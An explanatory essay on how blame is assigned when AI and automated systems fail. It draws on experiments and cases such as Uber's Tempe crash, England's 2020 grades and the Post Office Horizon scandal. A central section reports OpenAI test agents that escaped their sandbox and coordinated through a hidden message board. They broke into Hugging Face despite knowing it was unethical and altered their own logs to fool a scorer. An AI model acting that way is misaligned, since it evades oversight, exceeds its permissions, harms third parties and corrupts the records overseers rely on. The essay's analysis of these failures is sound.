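Companies can't count on avoiding blame this way. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. The EU is also introducing strict liability for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove that the producer was careless.

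### Handing over the blame

Leaders can also try to avoid blame before anything goes wrong. In his 2011 book *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood described how officials delegate risky work so that someone else will take the blame if it fails. For example, a minister might give an unpopular benefits service to a contractor and later condemn the contractor's mistakes. Hood also described two other methods, managing how the public sees a failure and following set procedures so that nobody has to exercise judgement. Officials who delegate work may also lose the credit if it succeeds.

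An AI agent could be even easier to blame than a contractor. A contractor can produce emails showing that a minister ignored its warnings, but an agent has nothing to gain by defending itself, and the company that blames it often controls its logs.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 people each solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to delegate. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

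Punishment mostly took the form of a smaller reward. After a failure, people who had relied on their own work received an average of €0.85, while people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person raised the reward only from €0.73 to €0.83, which could easily be chance. After a success, people who had delegated to the algorithm or to a person received about as much credit as those who had done the work themselves, although Hood's theory would suggest that they would receive less.

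However, Feier and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the algorithm protected people more than a human delegate did. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so it is weak evidence that machines are better scapegoats. Few participants seem to have planned to use machines as scapegoats, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference.

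Public officials may face more blame than participants in a laboratory, and some ethicists worry that officials will follow an algorithm's advice too readily because they expect punishment if they depart from it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two experiments that asked representative samples of Americans about judges who received such advice. Ozer and colleagues found no support for their hypotheses about blame. The judges still made the final decision, though, so the result may not apply to a council that lets an agent decide by itself.

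Neither experiment suggests that relying on a machine brings several times as much blame as relying on a person. A director who expects five times as much may be overestimating her risk. But the participants were judging strangers in short stories or laboratory tasks, and a newspaper calling for someone's resignation may assign blame differently.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine, especially if they could give it a general goal instead of exact rules. Over 80% cheated when they could set a general goal. The experiments did not measure blame, but Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that vague goals also reduce it, which would make them tempting. A board can make it harder to delegate this way by requiring managers to write down an agent's limits as well as its targets.

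Blaming the machine may not satisfy the public for long. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people were willing to punish machines for wrongdoing but felt that less justice had been done than when they punished a person. The public might then look for a person to punish, although that is a guess.

### Calling an agent "rogue"

Suppose the refund agent changes hundreds of customers' card details after reading a thief's message. If the company announces that a "rogue agent" altered the accounts, reporters are likely to ask what went wrong inside the software, because "rogue" suggests that the agent escaped from control. Reporters would instead ask who approved the agent's access if the company announced that it had let the agent alter accounts, though the agent did not need to and nobody had reviewed the permission.

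An agent that gets around a working restriction has done something its owners tried to prevent, but someone still decided how strong the restriction should be and how to test it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* similarly argues that the phrase "the system decided" can help people excuse harm by treating the software as the decision-maker.

None of these experiments tested the word "rogue". Petersen and Almor came closest in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). They gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version said the program "made an error when it recommended" a home cure. The other described the program more as the company's tool and said it had generated the recommendation.

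The wording had little visible effect. On a 100-point scale, students rated the company's responsibility at 72 on average when the story described the program as an agent and 69 when it described it as a tool. They rated the program's responsibility at 50 and 49. In Petersen and Almor's statistical model, which also accounted for students' experience with AI, the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility. This is weak evidence, since the averages differ slightly in the opposite direction. In the same model, the agent wording increased the program's responsibility only among students with less AI experience.

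There is better evidence that wording affects how people blame each other. Petersen and Almor describe an earlier experiment in which readers blamed a woman more, and thought she should pay more, if the text said that she "toppled the candle" rather than that "the candle toppled". Another team replicated the result. "Rogue" is a much stronger word than any in these experiments, so it might have a larger effect, or readers might recognise it as an excuse. Researchers could test this by describing the card-details incident with and without the word and asking readers who should have prevented it.

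### How one failure affects trust in other systems

A company can lose trust when a system it doesn't own fails. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants about failures in government services, such as allocating benefits. Participants generalised one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalised one human's failure to other humans. Their explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are.

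This differs from algorithm aversion before a decision because it concerns what people infer from a failure about systems they haven't seen fail. The inference can be reasonable, since copies of the same agent share its weaknesses. If two councils use unrelated systems, a failure in one is much weaker evidence about the other, but residents usually can't tell whether the systems are related.

A board therefore has a legitimate reason to consider public trust, even if its members would not be blamed personally. It could prepare for a competitor's failure by keeping a short public account of what its own agent can do and who can stop it. Apologising after its own agent fails may help less reliably. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* reviews earlier studies in which machines that accepted responsibility only sometimes regained trust.

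### Why the answers differ

Elish's idea suggests that the nearest person takes the blame, but Carro and Lagnado's participants often blamed the AI more. Both can be right under different conditions, but this is an interpretation because no experiment has varied all the conditions together.

The most useful difference is probably whether a person could have intervened. The human drivers in Awad's study could have saved the pedestrian, while the user who asked an AI to make money had no obvious chance to stop the hack. If so, we would expect people to blame a clerk who approves each refund more than a manager who started the agent last month. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Carro and Lagnado's version with a careless developer, participants blamed the user less than when the story had no developer, even though the user had left the AI unsupervised.

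The evidence is mixed on whether people blame an AI more when it seems more human. Nguyen and colleagues found only a very weak link between how much fault people assigned to an AI and how much they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel. Petersen and Almor also found that students' general tendency to see human qualities in objects didn't help predict their answers. But Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. A name and a friendly voice might still affect how much people blame a particular agent, even if their general attitudes to AI do not.

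Novelty could have a larger effect, though the evidence is indirect. In Petersen and Almor's study, the quarter of students with the least AI experience gave the program an average of 60 points of responsibility, while the quarter with the most gave it 34. Experience made no clear difference to the company's score. If the same happens as agents become familiar, people may blame the agents less without blaming companies more. But the experienced students may also have differed in other ways, and the study didn't compare new systems with old ones.

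Finally, participants can only choose from the answers that researchers give them. When Petersen and Almor offered the company, the program and the patients as options, participants assigned the most responsibility to the company. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which participants never blamed property more than its owner, but they were always asked to rate both. The paper acknowledges that people might answer differently if they rated only one.

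None of these experiments included company directors among the people participants could blame. Researchers could describe the refund agent's failure and ask participants to divide the blame among the agent, the clerk who reviewed its payments and the head of customer service. For half of the participants, the list would also include the directors, with a note that they had approved the agent without asking what its login allowed it to do. If the clerk's share of the blame fell sharply in that group, that would suggest people blame the nearest person partly because nobody has mentioned the board.

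## What have investigations found about the system and about its oversight?

Participants in a blame experiment read a short story with settled facts. After a real failure, however, the first account often comes from the organisation that ran the system, and investigators may need years to correct it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusual because two detailed reports on it appeared within about six weeks. They agree on most of what OpenAI's agents did, but only OpenAI's own report covers how people supervised the agents.

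### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July 2026. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public the day after.

In its technical report, published in August, OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of testing. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw and measures whether the agent can exploit it. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store. They used that store to leave each other messages and to get out of their environments.

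OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test: the filters that block dangerous hacking, the instructions that tell customers' agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. This was defensible, since a company that tests a model with its filters on learns more about the filters than about the model. But it meant that containing the agents depended almost entirely on the isolated environment.

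Between 8 and 13 July, the agents got around the limits on their internet access, found login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, and used those details to get into Hugging Face. Once they could run their own programs on one of its machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrative control over several groups of machines. They also copied private code. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers or their data.

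People and monitoring tools at OpenAI had noticed related activity several times before anyone stopped it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
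| 5 July | The software store had failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had taken administrative control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with some weaknesses fixed, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, and stopped the tests after linking the agents to the activity |

The on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend. The responders had already worked out, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, that agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off a hacking alarm. That would be an understandable mistake, but that reasoning would make the alarm nearly useless during the most dangerous tests.

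In early July, OpenAI removed a shared password and blocked the routes it knew about, but agents reached the internet through another weakness within hours of the new tests starting. The leaders in charge of the response had missed what the message board meant, so they had treated a group of agents looking for a way out as faulty software.

The slow response may also have made the agents worse. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents had an unintended message board and unintended internet access. Training often rewarded agents that cheated successfully, which made them more likely to cheat again. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task more and more often. A better response in May might therefore have closed the route and made the model less inclined to look for one.

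OpenAI expects its newer monitoring to give an extra day's warning, but that would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the agents continue after the June alert. The new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm may matter more than the monitoring.

### Conduct nobody had requested

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, but without the safeguards that customers get.

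Under its instructions, each agent was to use only the intended flaw and would fail the test if it used any other method. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined the attack anyway, apparently because it might help the other agents. Of the agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part.

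Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so removing the doubtful tasks might have prevented much of the trouble. But it would not have changed what agents do when they get stuck, and customers also give agents impossible tasks.

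OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they already had a way to work out the answers but expected a checker to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have got full marks by cheating without the attack, simply by submitting the answers they had.

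Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were all small experiments, but the researchers could not rule out more subtle alterations. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but altered records are still a problem for a company that relies on them to supervise its agents.

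### Did the agents "break loose"?

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. In September 2026 he said he would resist treating AI agents as actors that "break loose". By the end of that month, an FTC official had confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson had told lawmakers in April that the agency should apply its existing powers to deceptive claims about AI and to fraud committed with it. He was not asking to supervise the whole industry.

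Much of the evidence supports his reading. People at OpenAI chose to run the test without the usual safeguards, connected thousands of agents to one store, included tasks that may have been impossible, let the run continue after an alert, and restarted testing after the agents had taken over a system. Reporters and regulators who focus on what the agents did next may never ask who made those choices.

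Evidence also supports the opposite reading. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the instructions ruled out the kind of cheating they were attempting. OpenAI's report treats the incident as a security failure and also an alignment failure, in which the models pursued something other than what their developers intended. A company that thought it had only a security problem would strengthen its security controls and keep using the same agents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

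These readings conflict only if the attack had a single cause. If OpenAI had stopped the tests in June and closed every route out, the same agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face. If the agents had followed their instructions, they would not have attacked it, however weak the containment was. Either change could have prevented all of the harm, so it makes little sense to assign 60% of the cause to the agents and 40% to the company. A jury needs percentages that add up to 100 to divide the damages, but people trying to prevent another attack don't need to divide the blame that way.

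OpenAI's own figures show why it should work on both its agents' behavior and their containment. In early experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that it gives to customers' agents reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. That might still have been enough, since a single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once has to plan for a few to misbehave and for its containment to have a gap.

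Blaming only the company could also be unfair to its staff. They did not know about every weakness the agents used, because some were new even to the software's maker, but they did know about the message board. The fairest criticism is probably that OpenAI should have stopped when it saw agents doing things it did not understand, even though it could not have predicted where they would go next.

Other disputes about OpenAI in 2026 concerned a breach of a Medicare portal (a website for public health insurance) and the company's late notice to Australia. People decide when a company contacts a government, so an agent breaking loose would not explain the late notice.

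### Who examined OpenAI's oversight?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, read parts of about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, and spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers. That is far more access than outsiders usually get. But they had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, all about the agents and the test. Their scope did not cover how well the safeguards worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repair, the sightings in May, or how the behaviour arose in training.

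OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the researchers could state whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that took part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They acknowledged that the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

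The best evidence about OpenAI's oversight therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is more candid than one might expect, since a company trying only to protect itself could have left out the June alert. But OpenAI attributes the June decision to "on-call response staff" and does not name whoever approved the restart on 7 July. It says its board's safety committee reviewed the work afterwards, but not whether anyone senior had agreed beforehand to run such a test without the usual safeguards.

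According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, with independent researchers tracing misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts sooner from a narrower one, which is roughly what happened here.

As a result, OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped its training on 25 July. Hugging Face, which had no part in designing the test, had to lock out the intruders, replace its passwords and explain the breach to its users.

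### Why well-known cases can mislead

Four older cases show how a first explanation can differ from what investigators find later. They don't show how often that happens, because investigators looked into them only after serious harm or a formal complaint. If organisations blamed software for 1,000 failures and were right about 900, outsiders who investigated only 20 failures, chosen because the victims disputed the official story, could easily find that the organisation was wrong in all 20.

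Investigators also tend to find failures of oversight when they look for them. An inquiry with several years and the power to demand documents would probably find an ignored warning in most large organisations, including many that never had an accident. A fair estimate would need a random sample of failures, including small ones, and a comparison with similar organisations where nothing went wrong. Nobody seems to have done such a study for autonomous systems.

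### A death in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the first public explanation, the city's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the crash would have been hard to avoid, whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had walked out of the shadows.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, disagreed in its 2019 report. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to brake. But the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software detected that a crash was likely, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency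 braking while its own software was driving.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone for about a third of the drive. It also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against drivers trusting the software too much, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded its drivers, but managers rarely watched the videos. The NTSB also criticised Arizona, where the governor had invited companies to test driverless cars and the state had done little to oversee them.

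Read alone, the probable cause attributes the crash to the driver's failure to watch the road. She did fail to watch it, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charges. The case is an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, although the driver's responsibility was real. A more attentive driver might have saved Herzberg, but the next tired driver would still have been alone with the same software.

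Before returning its cars to public roads, Uber went back to two people in each car, restored the emergency braking and removed the one-second delay. None of these changes required a breakthrough in AI. *The Information* reported that an Uber manager had emailed executives days before the crash to warn them about frequent accidents and poorly trained drivers.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In August 2020, Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm made little use of the predicted grades. It used the school's recent results and the pupils' earlier attainment to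 calculate how many of each grade the school should receive, then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

This could be very unfair to individual pupils. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, and the current class's earlier results were no better than those of previous classes, even an excellent chemist in that class was unlikely to get the top grade. In very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead. Teachers tended to be generous, and private schools had more small classes, so private school pupils gained more.

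About 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. After four days of protest, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades if those were higher. By then some pupils had lost university places, and universities had to find room for many who now qualified.

In March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Ofqual to keep the overall distribution of grades similar to that of previous years, and the algorithm did so. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that Williamson had made the decision to use a statistical method. Taylor also acknowledged that it had been a mistake to think the public would ever accept the method. Ofqual shared responsibility with the minister because its own board oversaw the design.

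Outside experts might have helped, and in April the Royal Statistical Society had offered two members to advise Ofqual, but they declined to sign Ofqual's confidentiality agreement. In 2021, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the quality of official statistics, concluded that public confidence in a model depends on outside scrutiny as well as technical soundness. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the education department's most senior official lost his job on the day of Johnson's remark, but Williamson stayed for another year.

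### The Post Office and its trusted system

Boards can also trust a familiar system for too long. From 1999, Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Its errors made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office used its contracts with the subpostmasters who ran them to make them repay the apparent losses. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015.

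The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and first explained the shortfalls as theft or mistakes by subpostmasters. Many subpostmasters say the helpline told them that nobody else was having such problems. A rare fault is easy to mistake for crime when each victim appears to be alone. If an error caused a serious shortfall in one of every 200 branches each year, 14,000 branches would produce 70 suspects a year, and directors might not find 70 theft cases unusual for a large business that handles cash.

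Directors had several chances to learn that Horizon was unreliable. In 2013, independent accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults that had affected dozens of branches. The Post Office ended their work in 2015. The next chairman, Tim Parker, then asked a senior barrister to review the matter. The barrister recommended further investigation in 2016, but Parker, following legal advice, did not share the review with the rest of the board, which included a representative of the government, the Post Office's owner. In 2019, a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and courts began to quash convictions the following year.

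A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams has held hearings on all this, but it has published only the first of six volumes of its final report. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the volume's findings on compensation and on the suffering of those affected, which Williams called "disastrous". The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports that the volume did not settle who was responsible, although Williams wrote in it that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors.

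In July, Williams said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes would appear together and were still "some months away". The law requires him to warn everyone he intends to criticise and to consider their replies. This protects people from unfair blame, which matters because the scandal was itself about unfair blame. But in mid-November 2026, nearly two years after its last hearing, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed only Volume 1 on its website. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) warns that more victims will probably die before the rest appears.

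Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the scandal was a failure of governance more than of technology. Freeths is a law firm that represented subpostmasters in the 2019 case, so it knows the evidence well but isn't neutral. The firm points out that the Post Office took in millions of pounds from subpostmasters to cover losses that did not exist, and did not ask why its figures made no sense. Still, without Horizon's errors, there would have been far fewer false shortfalls for people to treat as proof of theft when deciding to prosecute.

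By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The average payment was about £124,000 per claimant, and much of the money was public. Those who ran the Post Office have so far faced milder consequences. Rowe reports that police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution, but the files prosecutors need to decide on charges may not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028.

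### Air Canada's chatbot

A small Canadian case produced the clearest ruling on who is responsible for a system's mistakes. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline then refused his claim because its policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

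Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in 2024, saying it suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

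The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that broke into another company. The tribunal also didn't need to find out which manager had approved the chatbot or how anyone had tested it. This helps customers, who can recover their money without understanding the airline's internal affairs, but it also means a company can pay C$812 without learning why its chatbot contradicted its website.

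### Taking the system away

Removing the system is the most visible way for an organisation to show that it has acted after a failure. Removal protects people from that system while it stays off. It does much less to protect them from the next one if the same managers approve it with the same kind of test and the same staff handle its alerts in the same way.

When OpenAI rebuilt the software store on 6 July, it erased the agents' message board, but agents had set up another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to take administrative control of the store again. These agents ran on a different research model, so locking away the model that had attacked Hugging Face could not have prevented this. OpenAI's new rules on alerts address the June decision more directly than any change of model could, though only OpenAI has reported on how well they work.

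After the government abandoned the algorithm's lower grades in 2020, England's grading became too generous. In January 2021, after cancelling exams again, Williamson promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms. Across the UK, the share of A-levels awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to over 38% in 2020 and nearly 45% in 2021. Pupils probably hadn't improved that much during the pandemic. Even without the algorithm, ministers had to choose between keeping grades comparable over the years and trusting each teacher's judgement, and many pupils' grades in 2021 were less informative to universities than grades had been before.

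The household-goods company could make the same mistake if its refund agent changed customers' card details and the board responded by bringing back the clerks. The directors would never find out why nobody reviewed the agent's login, whether other programs have similar access, or why the alert took eight weeks to reach them. A year later, they might approve a stock-ordering agent from a different supplier, satisfied that it isn't the one that failed. A better response would be to switch off the refund agent and then check every other program that can change customers' accounts.

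The Post Office has chosen companies to replace Fujitsu in running Horizon. They may well run it better, but they cannot make the Post Office investigate when a subpostmaster insists that the computer is wrong.

### What aviation does after an accident, and before one

Aviation has for decades kept accident investigation separate from punishment. Under international rules dating from 1951, the sole purpose of an official investigation is to prevent further accidents, while courts and regulators deal with liability. In the United States, the NTSB investigates but cannot fine anyone or write regulations, and the law bars lawyers from using its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to help the NTSB establish the facts, but they cannot write its analysis or choose its questions. OpenAI partly chose the questions for the METR and Redwood work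 by agreeing its scope.

Pilots and others can also report mistakes before anyone gets hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports instead.

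NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. If a person breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. They have revealed problems such as confusing charts, similar call signs and badly placed switches, which perhaps no single airline had seen often enough to recognise as a pattern. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the number of reports to calculate how often a mistake occurs.

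American airlines became very safe in the same period. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, cockpit warnings and training surely account for much of this, and their effect is hard to separate from that of investigations and reports. Investigators, though, recommended many of the warnings and much of the training. The evidence is at least good enough to reject the common worry that protecting people who admit mistakes makes everyone careless.

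A reporting system like aviation's could have been useful for AI agents in May 2026. The OpenAI team that saw an agent reaching the internet could have sent a report to an independent body, which could have asked other developers, without naming OpenAI, whether their agents were leaving each other messages. This would be harder than in aviation, where pilots at different airlines fly the same aircraft. AI companies guard the details of their models, and a leaked report about a weakness could help a thief. Some reports might also describe a company's deliberate decisions, which aviation's protection for honest mistakes was never meant to excuse.

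Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, and 67 people died. The route that brought helicopters and airliners together there had stayed open, even though the NTSB found that the FAA already had records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when they had come fairly close to each other. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.
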